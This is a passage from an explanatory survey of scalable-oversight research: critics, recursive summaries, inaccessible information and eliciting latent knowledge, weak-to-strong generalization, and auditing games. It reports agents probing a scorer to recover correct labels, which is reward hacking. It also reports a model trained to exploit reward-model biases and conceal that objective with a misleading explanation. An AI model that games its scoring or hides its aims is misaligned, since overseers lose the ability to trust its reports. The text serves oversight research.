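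H, rather than X, answers that last question by looking it up, and immediately gets the correct answer. Christiano and colleagues call such lookups "primitive questions", and they are the only way that H and the copies of X working together learn anything about the shuffle. All the steps above them are reasoning, so without the lookups H could keep splitting the question forever and never find the card.

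The model X learned all five puzzles almost as fast as a model trained directly on correct answers. X needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls for help with splitting questions, depending on the puzzle, while the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers. But H, which provided that help, was a short program, and the researchers already knew how to split the puzzles, so the results do not show that people can split real problems. For a real case, Christiano and colleagues sketch how a person might compare two transit designs by asking about cost, usefulness and risks. They note that combining the answers takes value judgements as well as facts.

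### Summarising books without reading them

The first large test with people came three years later, when Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) published *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. The model summarised a book passage by passage, then summarised groups of about ten of those summaries, and continued until it had a single summary of the book. People rated each summary only against the text the model had received at that stage, so nobody had to read a whole book to give feedback. Wu and colleagues estimate that feedback from people who had read the whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

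For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020 and rated the summaries. The best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7 just over 5% of the time and 5 out of 7 just over 15% of the time, but on average they were much worse than summaries written by people. Whole-book summaries scored lower than the summaries at any single stage, because mistakes from every stage added up.

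The raters could have judged a whole-book summary if they had had time to read the book, so the method reduced a reasoning advantage. But it also created new gaps in information. When the model summarized earlier summaries, neither it nor the person rating the result could see details that those summaries had dropped. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model was given only the passage and reported a proposal of marriage. Wu and colleagues also worry about themes, such as growing resentment, that an author builds from details too small to appear in any chapter summary.

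### Critics for summaries and code

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, gave people a passage and a summary of one aspect of it, and asked them to find as many flaws in the summary as they could. Those who also saw eight criticisms written by a model found about 50% more flaws.

People who had help from the critic might have believed bad criticisms, so Saunders and colleagues also used summaries whose writers had deliberately hidden a flaw. People found the hidden flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. The writers judged about the same share of criticisms valid in both cases, 73% when people worked alone and 71% when they had help. Everyone had the full passage and no time limit, so the critic reduced a reasoning advantage, mostly by drawing attention to things that people had overlooked.

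Two years later, OpenAI tried critics on code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. They then trained a model called CriticGPT to write reviews that people rated highly, rather than to win an argument as critics in debate must. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves, even though they typically had five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review.

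McAleese and colleagues give three main reasons for the contractors' poor results, in order of importance: their reviews were too short, they sometimes did not know the particular software library, and some bugs were very hard to spot. The first and third concern effort and skill, so CriticGPT mainly reduced a reasoning advantage. The second is partly an information advantage, although the contractors were allowed to consult reference manuals.

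CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training examples that a first rater had called flawless. Where it reported a problem, a second rater agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who checked such examples without a critique gave a similarly low rating 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat overstates how much the critic helps people judge answers, because the 24% comes only from examples in which it had reported a problem.

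CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones, so human involvement still helped. McAleese and colleagues describe critiques as only the first step of recursive reward modeling and say they do not know whether critiques would work for the later steps.

### Critiques of critiques

As a second step, people could judge the critiques. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, propose that judging a critique is easier than writing one, and that judging a critique of a critique is easier still. They first tested this with 32 people and no AI. Some answered multiple-choice questions, others compared two of those answers before giving their own, and others compared two such comparisons. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% to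 83% and then to 91%.

Later participants benefited from more work by other people, so Wen and colleagues also compared their accuracy with that of majority votes that took the same total effort. A majority vote among five people who answered separately was 82% accurate, while the critique of critiques was 91% accurate. The gain was smaller on other tests. On civil service questions, for example, the vote reached 84% and the critique of critiques reached 86%. Each test had only 64 questions.

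Participants then judged answers and critiques written by two versions of the Qwen2.5 model, on harder questions where the AI did better than they did. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test and AI | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI answers | Person with AI critiques too | Person with AI critiques of critiques too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8 | 46.1 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
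| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8 | 63.3 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, 7B | 34.4 | 52.3 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, 72B | 34.4 | 65.6 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

People who saw the AI's answers did better than the AI in all four rows, which is encouraging for oversight. But most of the improvement came from seeing the answers. Adding critiques helped in three rows and hurt in one, and adding another level helped in only one. Differences of a few points could easily be due to chance, so these results provide little evidence that the recursion itself helps people oversee an AI.

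The questions came from mathematics and reading comprehension, and Wen and colleagues left general knowledge out of the civil service test to focus on thinking instead of recall. Their experiments therefore concern a reasoning advantage. The models did poorly on the same exercise. When shown one right and one wrong answer to a hard question, Gemma 2 9B gave the right answer only 42% of the time, and Qwen2.5 14B did so 56% of the time. Both models are small and now old, so these results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

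More recent work tries to make AI evaluators reason better. Because training a reward model on its final verdict alone is not enough, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) also rewards it for writing critiques that resemble human ones. Similarity to a human critique was about 86% accurate as a signal, and the errors made training less stable. *EnGRICH* (2026) instead extracts general criteria from human critiques and uses them to train the evaluator on examples that no person has critiqued. It reports improvements on seven tests of reward models. These methods help build the assistants that recursive reward modeling needs, but they do not test whether an assisted person can oversee a stronger AI.

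In one experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), the human raters improved with practice until AI assistance no longer helped them. This seems more likely when an assistant supplies a skill that people can learn than when it looks up a different fact for each question. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of methods for overseeing AI agents, says it is too early to rank recursive reward modeling against debate for use in real products.

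### Knowledge that nobody can look up

In all of these experiments, somebody on the overseer's side could find the relevant facts in a passage, a manual or the question itself. The tram forecast was different, because it depended on what the AI had absorbed in training. Christiano (2020), in *Inaccessible Information*, calls such knowledge inaccessible. For example, developers can train a model to predict what Alice will say next by comparing its predictions with what she says. The model may become very good at this because it represents Alice's thoughts in detail, but developers cannot use the same method to train it to report those thoughts, because they have no record of them to compare with its reports.

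The Alignment Newsletter defines accessible information more exactly in its summary of Christiano's post. Information is accessible if people can check it directly, or if a model trained on things they can check would also get it right. For example, a model trained to predict what will happen in a day might also be good at predicting what will happen in a month.

Saunders and colleagues found what may be a small example of the problem. They had a model write two summaries, then chose between them either by the model's own judgement of which was flawed or by how serious people thought its criticisms were. The model's own judgement picked better summaries, so the model seemed to detect flaws that it did not put into words. Larger models did not close this gap. Saunders and colleagues suggest the gap might arise because a model recognises the style of a careless writer without knowing what the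 mistake is. In two of their four artificial tasks, including simple addition, the gap was reversed.

Whether more reasoning could help depends on the case. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* describes a world that has machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics, where a model learns to predict the positions of the planets from a few hundred days of observations. People can check the predictions by waiting, but they can't check what the model has learned about why the planets move. They might work out the explanation themselves by reasoning, since Newton found the laws of motion without such a model.

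Christiano's translation case is harder. A model trains on huge amounts of text in English and in a language that none of its overseers knows, with no translations between the two. It becomes fluent in both, so it may well be able to translate. But the overseers cannot tell a faithful translation from a fluent English sentence that means something else.

Splitting the task does not help the overseers. They can divide a book into chapters, sentences, and then words, but someone still has to say what each word means, and only the model can. The card puzzle without lookups has the same problem.

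The overseers may have the foreign text too. With unlimited time they might then decipher the language, so part of the model's lead would be a reasoning advantage. But reading a billion words at 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, would take one person about 23 years. Ten thousand people could share the reading and finish in a day, but none of them would have learned the language. One reader's observations about a word would help the others only if somebody wrote them down. Until then, the model has learned facts that nobody on the overseers' side has, which is an information advantage.

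### Writing down what the model learned

The overseers could ask the model what the words mean, but as *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* points out, developers can train a model to answer only those questions whose answers people know. On other questions, it might tell the truth or say what people would believe. Telling which of these it is doing is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

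Beth Barnes wrote the post in 2021, based on work with Christiano, to explain a different approach called imitative generalization. Developers search for a text, z, that would teach people what the model has learned. For the unknown language, z might be a dictionary and a grammar. The search looks for the text with the highest score:

score(z) = log₂ P_H(z) + Σ log₂ P_H(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

P_H(z) is how plausible people find the text z before seeing the data. P_H(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability people assign to the correct answer yᵢ when they see the question xᵢ after reading z. The sum covers all the questions with known answers.

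Suppose the data are 100 sentences in the unknown language, each with a missing word and two words to choose from. The original text shows which word is right. With no notes, people guess and lose one point per sentence, for a score of −100. Suppose instead they get a short dictionary and grammar with a plausibility of 2⁻²⁰, which lowers the score by 20 points. If these notes let them give the right word a probability of 80% each time, they lose another 32 points, for a score of −52. A list of the 100 right words would make their predictions perfect, but it is no more plausible than any other of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists, so it also scores −100. The search therefore selects the dictionary and grammar, the only one of the three options that would help with a new sentence.

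People could not score millions of candidate texts, so developers would train models to imitate their judgements. Once the search has selected a final text, developers would train another model to answer new questions as people would after reading it.

This works only if people can read z. If z could be anything, the best choice might be a copy of the original model's weights, and people would again have to trust its answers to new questions. When people can read z, they decide how its contents apply. Readability also distinguishes the method from asking a model for a prediction and an explanation, since the model might not have used its explanation to make the prediction. In imitative generalization, people make the predictions and have to rely on z to do so.

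For a modern AI, z would probably be far too long for anyone to read. People would then need amplification or debate to help them consult it, much as the accountant needed help with 10,000 pages of records. Imitative generalization would have turned an information advantage into a reasoning advantage, which amplification and debate are better suited to reduce. But judging whether z is plausible is harder to divide into parts, because two claims that each look reasonable alone may be unlikely together. Barnes presents imitative generalization as a research proposal with serious open questions.

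### Could ordinary reasoners match Ramanujan?

Some skills may also be impossible to write down. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, a 2019 forum post, raises this problem for amplification. HCH is an idealised version of amplification in which a person can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. The question is whether such a tree of people could know everything known by an AI that proved theorems as the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan did, seemingly by sudden insight.

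In one famous story, someone asked Ramanujan to find n and x for a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500 and the numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as those to its right. Ramanujan immediately gave a continued fraction, a kind of nested fraction, that solved the problem for streets of every length. When asked how, he said he had known as soon as he heard the problem that the answer was a continued fraction.

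According to the post, people reasoning in explicit steps can check Ramanujan's results, since mathematicians have now proved nearly all of his roughly 3,900 claims, but they probably could not reproduce the intuition that led him to them. Unlike the translation case, this one requires no new observations of the world, so the question is whether many small pieces of reasoning can replace one person's intuition.

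One reply is that the stories exaggerate. The condition on the houses is x² = n(n + 1)/2, which rearranges to (2n + 1)² − 8x² = 1. This is a case of Pell's equation, which mathematicians have long solved with continued fractions, and the answer for this street is n = 288 and x = 204. An experienced mathematician could see the connection within a minute. Ramanujan also famously remarked that 1729 is the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two ways, but he had written this in a notebook years earlier. The mathematician Bruce Berndt, who worked through the notebooks, believes that Ramanujan reasoned out every step.

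If Berndt is right, a tree of people could in principle follow the same steps as Ramanujan. But Ramanujan recognised Pell's equation quickly because he had spent thousands of hours on similar problems. The people in the tree would have to repeat that practice or receive its results in writing.

Another reply is that untangling the opaque reasoning of an AI with such intuition could take vastly more computation than Christiano assumed, and might even require new mathematical theory. The tree would have to work out how the AI reasons and then reproduce that reasoning, which he assumed would take only a fixed multiple of the AI's own computation.

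A third, less ambitious suggestion is to accept only computations that can be understood within the tree's budget and to treat any others as a problem. An overseer who applied this rule to Ramanujan would have had to set aside some of his results for decades, until other mathematicians proved them.

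## Weak-to-strong generalization

Debate and recursive reward modeling are meant to improve the overseer's verdicts. Weak-to-strong generalization instead uses the verdicts as training labels without correcting their mistakes, and relies on the stronger model to be more accurate than those labels.

### Training on flawed labels

Burns and colleagues tested this in 2023 with a small language model as the overseer. The experiment had three steps.

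1. They trained the small model, called the weak supervisor, on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples.
2. They trained a larger model, called the strong student, on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers. Its score, the strong ceiling, estimates how well the larger model can do the task.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers:

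PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 80%. The PGR is then (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0. The measure becomes unstable when the supervisor is close to the ceiling. If the supervisor scored 79%, the same student would have a PGR of −4.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computation in training as the smallest.

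| Task | PGR from plain training on weak labels | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as science questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers (from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap) |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% for some pairs of similar size | Going through models of intermediate size, each labelling examples for the next |
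| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people prefer | About 10%, rarely over 20% | Extra training on the conversations without the preferences (10 to 20 points) |

The confidence method trains the student on a mix of the supervisor's label and the student's own prediction. For the largest students, the label eventually made up a quarter of the mix and the student's yes-or-no prediction made up the rest. With those weights, if the supervisor gives a statement a 20% chance of being true and the student predicts that it is true, the training target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8.

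Burns and colleagues could not explain why students did so badly at predicting people's preferences. Correct labels may have taught the ceiling model something new about the raters' tastes, which a student with poor labels could not have recovered from its own knowledge.

Burns and colleagues point out two ways in which the experiment may be easier than the real problem. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so they may easily copy human mistakes, whereas these students had not been trained to imitate small models. Second, the students had already been trained on a great deal of human writing about similar tasks, but nobody will have written superhuman answers for a future model to learn from.

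A smaller experiment with images avoids the second problem, because the student had learned from pictures without labels and had never seen anyone do the task. Its supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time. The student reached 64.2%, recovering 42% of the gap between AlexNet and the 74.9% ceiling.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

Later experiments with other models produced similar gains. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) averaged the results of 12 model pairs on 15 of the language tasks. Supervisors scored 79.2%, students 82.5% and the ceiling models 86.3%, which gives a PGR of 46%.

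Several groups have tried to stop the student from learning bad labels. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) trained a classifier to recognise questions that the strong model could already answer, and used the model's own labels for those. This beat the methods they compared it with on three benchmarks. *Trust Functions* (2026) has the student learn when to trust the supervisor. It notes that earlier methods consistently fell short of training on correct answers, and warns that confident but wrong labels can derail training when the new questions differ from the old ones.

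*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave the problem to nine AI agents. The task was choosing the better of two chat replies. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

That figure should be treated with caution because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and each time they received a score calculated from the correct answers. Some worked out correct labels by changing one answer and checking whether the score rose. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and code. But another leading method added only half a point, within the range of chance, when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with data from Anthropic's real training process. That method corrects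 weak labels using the strong model's own preferences, which were too faint on this data to help. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that they asked for those preferences in the wrong way.

### Why a student can beat its teacher

A student model trained to copy a teacher's flawed labels can end up more accurate than the labels. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) offers an explanation based on how far the student disagrees with its teacher.

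Suppose a teacher estimates how many hours each of four software fixes will take. Fixes 1 and 2 are the same kind of job, and so are fixes 3 and 4. The student represents jobs only by their kind, so it must give both fixes in a pair the same estimate.

| | Fix 1 | Fix 2 | Fix 3 | Fix 4 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True hours | 4 | 4 | 10 | 10 | |
| Teacher | 3 | 7 | 9 | 13 | 5 |
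| Student | 5 | 5 | 11 | 11 | 1 |

The student gets as close to the teacher as it can by averaging the teacher's two estimates for each kind of job. Its estimates differ from the teacher's by 2 hours each time, an average squared difference of 4. That is exactly how much the error falls, from 5 to 1. The general result is:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

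All three quantities are average squared differences. The result follows from treating each list of estimates as a point in space. The lists that the student can produce form a flat surface, which contains the true values but not the teacher's estimates. Training takes the student to the point on the surface nearest to the teacher. The line from the teacher to that point meets the surface at a right angle, so by Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from teacher to truth equals the squared distance from teacher to student plus the squared distance from student to truth.

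The proof assumes that the truth is among the answers the student can give. If the jobs really took 3, 7, 9 and 13 hours, the teacher would be exactly right and the student's averaging would introduce an error of 4. The disagreement between teacher and student is 4 in both situations, so the overseer cannot use it to tell them apart.

The set of possible students must also be convex, meaning that a blend of any two possible students is also one. This is true if developers train only a final layer that adds up the model's existing features, but not in general if they train the whole network. The theorem assumes numerical estimates, squared errors and a student that finds the best available fit. Charikar and colleagues expect a similar result for yes-or-no answers, with extra terms in the formula.

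Other researchers have relaxed some of these conditions. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to other measures of error. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) drops the convexity requirement and shows that a student can improve on its teacher by approximating an average over possible teachers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) warns that a student trained for too long will fit the teacher's mistakes.

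The repair times also show that a student keeps its teacher's consistent mistakes. The teacher's errors were −1, +3, −1 and +3 hours, which is an overestimate of 1 hour on every job plus a swing of 2 hours up or down. Averaging removed the swing but not the overestimate. If the teacher overestimated every job because nobody had told it that the team now uses faster tools, the student would learn to overestimate too. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves a related result, that training on biased labels does not in general converge on the truth.

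### What labels can pass on

A supervisor labels examples using what it sees and knows, so its labels cannot contain facts the supervisor lacks. When the strong student is right and the supervisor is wrong, the student must have used the question itself or something it had already learned. Weak-to-strong generalization can therefore elicit either an information advantage or a reasoning advantage, but only if the student already represents what it needs.

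Weak-to-strong generalization gives the overseer neither an information advantage nor a reasoning advantage. A reviewer who has labelled a thousand payment fixes still has no server log and cannot follow what the two servers do. If the trained model rejects a fix the reviewer would have approved, the reviewer is no better able to check which of them is right.

Whether the model uses the information it has depends on how the reviewer's mistakes are distributed. Suppose the reviewer labels 1,000 fixes and gets 200 wrong, and the model has access to the logs.

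If the 200 mistakes among the 1,000 labels are random slips, the rule "approve fixes that work" matches 800 labels, and no simple rule is likely to match more. If the reviewer made all 200 mistakes because they didn't have the logs, the rule "approve fixes that look right without the logs" matches all 1,000, while "approve fixes that work" still matches only 800. In the second case, training the AI to match the labels favours learning to predict what the reviewer will approve over learning which fixes work.

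Mistakes caused by a missing fact tend to follow a pattern. The reviewer gives the same verdict whatever is in the log, and an AI that can see the code can learn to predict that verdict. Mistakes in reasoning are sometimes scattered, as when someone slips in a long calculation. But a reviewer who has never considered that two servers might interfere with each other will approve every fix with that fault, and the AI can learn this mistake just as easily. Whether the method works depends directly on whether the AI student can predict the mistakes, so it is only roughly true that the method can overcome bad reasoning but not missing information.

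### Random mistakes and predictable ones

Burns and colleagues tested this in a simplified setting where the student had only an information advantage. They used a language model to turn each science question into a long list of numbers. The supervisor was a simple classifier that was given only the first part of each list, while the student got all of it. The student barely improved on the supervisor.

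They then replaced the supervisor's labels with correct labels, flipping enough of them at random to make them as inaccurate as the supervisor's. This time the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they added random flips to a supervisor's labels, the student recovered roughly the supervisor's original accuracy. As with the repair times, the student removed the random mistakes and kept the predictable ones.

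One test with full language models added the supervisor's answer to the end of each question, which made the supervisor's mistakes trivially easy to copy. Average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% with plain training, and from about 80% to 5% with the confidence method. A future AI that can predict its overseer's opinion of any piece of work might also be able to copy the overseer's mistakes easily.

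Today's students usually copy their supervisors imperfectly. In the main experiments, larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. But when the gap between student and supervisor was large, students often improved at first and then got worse as they learned the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping training at the best point would have raised PGR on the language tasks by 15 points, but finding that point required the correct answers.

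### Training only on easy examples

An overseer could avoid many predictable mistakes by labelling only easy examples. Burns and colleagues tested this with chess puzzles, where the overseer and the model both see the whole position, so any gap between them comes from reasoning and practice. They trained models only on puzzles rated below a difficulty cutoff, using cutoffs between 800 and 1,300. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those in their training, often up to a rating of about 1,500. On puzzles rated above 2,000, they did no better than without the training, and sometimes slightly worse.

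The results for language tasks were more encouraging. Large models trained only on easy questions often did well on harder ones, though including harder questions with correct labels in training generally helped.

Even if all the labels on easy examples are correct, they do not determine whether the model will follow the truth or the overseer's opinion on harder questions, because the two agree on every easy example.

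### The diamond in the vault

This is the central difficulty of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it represents internally. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that predicts what cameras will show and uses the predictions to choose actions that lead to good results. In the best-known version, the AI guards a diamond in a vault. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond. The AI may represent the theft internally, because it has to track the tampering to predict the picture, but a person watching the camera would still see the diamond.

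The overseer wants to know whether the diamond is still there, so developers train a reporter, a part of the system that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions about it. They train the reporter on scenes that people have labelled, and it could learn to answer in two ways.

An honest reporter translates what the AI represents. If the AI represents the diamond as stolen, the reporter answers that it is gone. A human simulator instead works out what the camera shows and answers with what a person would conclude from it. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares two worlds with identical camera images, one where the diamond is safe and one where someone has stolen it. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both.

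Suppose people label 10,000 scenes, including 100 in which they miss the tampering and answer "safe". The honest reporter matches 9,900 labels and the human simulator matches all 10,000. Without those 100 scenes, the two reporters would tie. The experimenters could secretly stage some thefts and label those scenes correctly, which would penalize a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer. But a reporter could learn to simulate someone who knew about the staged thefts, and still miss a kind of tampering that nobody had thought to stage.

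The AI and the person receive the same camera feed, so the AI has a reasoning advantage if the fake picture has a flaw, such as a shadow that falls the wrong way. The person could find the flaw with enough time, or another AI could point it out, and the person could then correct the label.

If the pictures are identical whether or not the diamond is there, studying them cannot reveal whether it is. The AI must know about the theft from something else, such as patterns it learned from millions of earlier recordings about which events lead to tampering. The overseer doesn't know these patterns, so the AI has an information advantage in this version. Whether the diamond is there is then inaccessible information in Christiano's sense, because nobody can check the reporter's answer.

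People given all the earlier recordings might still need far more time than anyone has to find the patterns in them. The AI's remaining advantage would then be in reasoning. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes a gap between what an AI can learn through training and what people could learn through scientific inquiry with similar computing resources.

### Reading the answer inside the model

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built a small version of the problem by training 96 models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the question and to make systematic mistakes when the name was Bob. In the addition task, for example, when the name is Bob, a model accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, as in 42 + 35 = 87.

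The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They used Alice's easiest questions for training, where an overseer could plausibly check the answers, and Bob's hardest for testing. A probe that had learned to predict the model's output would repeat Bob's mistakes, much as a human simulator repeats a person's, while one that had learned to read the model's knowledge would still give the right answers.

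The best type of probe mostly tracked the truth, recovering 75% of the gap between a probe that predicted Bob's answers and one trained on the truth. When the researchers ignored difficulty and tested only the switch from Alice to Bob, it recovered 89%. So the models generally represented the correct answer even when they gave a wrong one.

This is good evidence that such knowledge can be read, but the setting was favourable because Mallen and colleagues had trained every model to give correct answers in Alice's name, even to hard questions. Training may never have led the AI guarding the diamond to express its knowledge in a form that a simple probe can find. Probes trained without labels on all the questions, including Bob's, did much worse, and the better of two such methods recovered only 36%.

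Mallen and colleagues trace the problem to an information asymmetry between a superhuman AI and the people judging it. A probe reduces an information advantage if it passes on a fact the overseer lacked, such as the theft of the diamond. But the overseer has to trust the probe on the questions where nobody can test it. In other work, researchers have tried to extract secrets planted in a model. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tried this with a hidden word.

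### Learning without any labels

If the strong model already has the knowledge, the supervisor's labels may be unnecessary. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had models label examples themselves and then trained them on those labels. Their method searches for the set of labels with the highest score:

score = α × (how well the model can predict each label from all the others) − (number of contradictions)

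The number α sets the balance between the two parts. The first part is the sum of the log probabilities the model gives to the labels. Suppose the model has to label the claims "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests", along with the reverse of each. Labeling the first two true and their reverses false creates no contradictions, and each label makes the others easier to predict because they all fit a single idea of harmlessness.

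On questions about common misconceptions, this method reached 90.9% accuracy, compared with 92.0% for training on correct labels. On school mathematics it reached 77.0%, compared with 78.1%. It did better than human labels at judging which of two chat replies was more helpful and harmless, with 68.0% accuracy compared with 65.5%.

The clearest comparison with human overseers came from a task that people do poorly. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model had to identify which the man wrote. People were right 60% of the time. The model reached 80% without labels, about the same as with correct labels. People and the model saw the same posts, so the model's advantage came from patterns of writing that it had learned in training, without needing human labels to teach it those patterns.

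In another test, the researchers decided to prefer any poem that mentioned the sun and asked the model to pick the better of two poems. The model did no better than guessing because nobody had told it about this preference. The overseer had the information advantage, and the model could not make up for it by keeping its own labels consistent with one another.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It treats the pretrained model as a prior, an initial estimate of which answers are likely, and shows that looking for coherent answers keeps the result close to that prior. By the same logic, the method will do badly where the prior is wrong or contains no information about what the overseer wants.

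Wen, Ankner and colleagues also complicate the claim that random mistakes do the least harm. They compared the model's own labels with correct labels randomly corrupted to the same accuracy. The model did better with its own labels, even though their mistakes were presumably less random. The researchers suspect this is because those labels fit the model's understanding of the task. A predictable mistake may therefore do little harm if the model would have made it anyway, while a supervisor's mistake can replace something the model knew.

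### What the supervisor adds

The supervisor's labels can also contain facts that the student lacks. Goel and colleagues measured this by comparing each student with its supervisor and with the ceiling model, which was trained on correct answers.

On questions that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right, students answered 71.9% correctly. The supervisor could not have taught them those answers, so training must have brought out knowledge they already had. On questions that the ceiling model got wrong and the supervisor got right, students answered 42.2% correctly, which Goel and colleagues attribute to knowledge passing from the supervisor to the student.

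Some of the 42.2% may be luck, because retraining a model on almost any labels changes some of its answers to borderline questions. Researchers could estimate how much by training two copies on correct answers and counting how often one is right where the other is wrong. Other evidence also suggests that supervisors contribute something. Students gained more on tasks where their mistakes overlapped less with the supervisor's, although the relationship was much weaker after Goel and colleagues controlled for differences in accuracy.

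If a student could combine everything its supervisor and the ceiling model knew, the average ceiling would rise from 86.3% to 89.2%, and the PGR in these experiments would fall from 46% to 33%. The usual ceiling therefore understates what the pair could achieve. Goel and colleagues also found, across 130 models, that more capable models make more similar mistakes. As models improve, an AI supervisor may therefore have less to add and be less likely to notice the student's mistakes.

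### Failures that nobody notices

Most of these experiments used tasks where the truth is one of the most prominent features a model represents. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, made other features more prominent. They gave models a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem, and added a character who agreed with one of them at random. Most methods that used no labels, or labels only on easy examples, lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

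The agreeing character is a simple stand-in for the overseer, and the models often followed the character's opinion instead of the mathematics. Similarly, when the task was to identify which statements by politicians were true, nearly every method sorted them more by political leaning than by accuracy.

Training on easy examples sometimes worked surprisingly well. A probe trained only on which of two numbers was larger could help tell safe computer commands from malicious ones. Given one of each, it would rank them correctly 87% of the time using a model with 70 billion parameters, but 67% using one with 8 billion. Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong training itself, but some of the methods they tested resemble its confidence method.

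The researchers could measure all these failures because they had the correct answers. If an overseer used such a method to catch an AI breaking the law in ways that people would not notice, the overseer would have no correct answers to compare with, and might not learn that the method had failed until after a catastrophe.

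## Auditing games and the auditor's access to the model

Auditing games provide a correct answer to check the audit against, which an overseer normally lacks. After the auditors, or blue team, give their verdict, the red team reveals what it planted in the model.

The organisers also choose what the auditors can use. With black-box access, auditors can only send text to the model and read its replies. The organisers may also let them search the training data, inspect the model's weights and internal activity, or train the model further. Outside a game, the developer makes this choice. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) says that external auditors of unreleased models generally get only black-box access.

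An auditor may or may not have evidence such as the model's weights, training data and written reasoning. The hidden property is often a fact about the model's own aims, which the model may represent internally but the auditor does not know. Auditing games therefore seem to test only an information advantage. The target models usually reason no better than the people investigating them, so more access should be enough to remove that advantage.

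### A model that exploited its reward model

Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues described the best-known auditing game in March 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Four human teams investigated a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit the biases of reward models by giving answers they would score highly, even if people would not want them. The model concealed this objective, but three of the four teams discovered it.

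Later that year, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B. They followed the same three stages as the original but used some simpler training methods.

1. They trained the model on made-up documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for answers that recommend films or give numbers with needless decimal places.
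2. They trained it to exploit these biases, but left five of them out of this stage. The model learned to exploit those five too, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim rather than a list of habits.
3. They trained it to hide the objective. According to the documents, reward models give extremely low scores to answers that admit to flaws in the training process, so hiding the objective also serves it.

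In one conversation, the model explained photosynthesis and then recommended two documentaries. When the user asked why it had recommended them, the model without the third stage of training answered that reward models prefer such endings. The model with that stage answered that the recommendations were valuable for anyone who wanted to learn more.

Recommending a documentary takes no special skill, and a person who had read the training documents could easily have recognised the pattern. The model's advantage was mainly information. Anthropic's later work with automated auditors supports this, because searching the training data and using tools that read the model's internal activity were key to winning the game.

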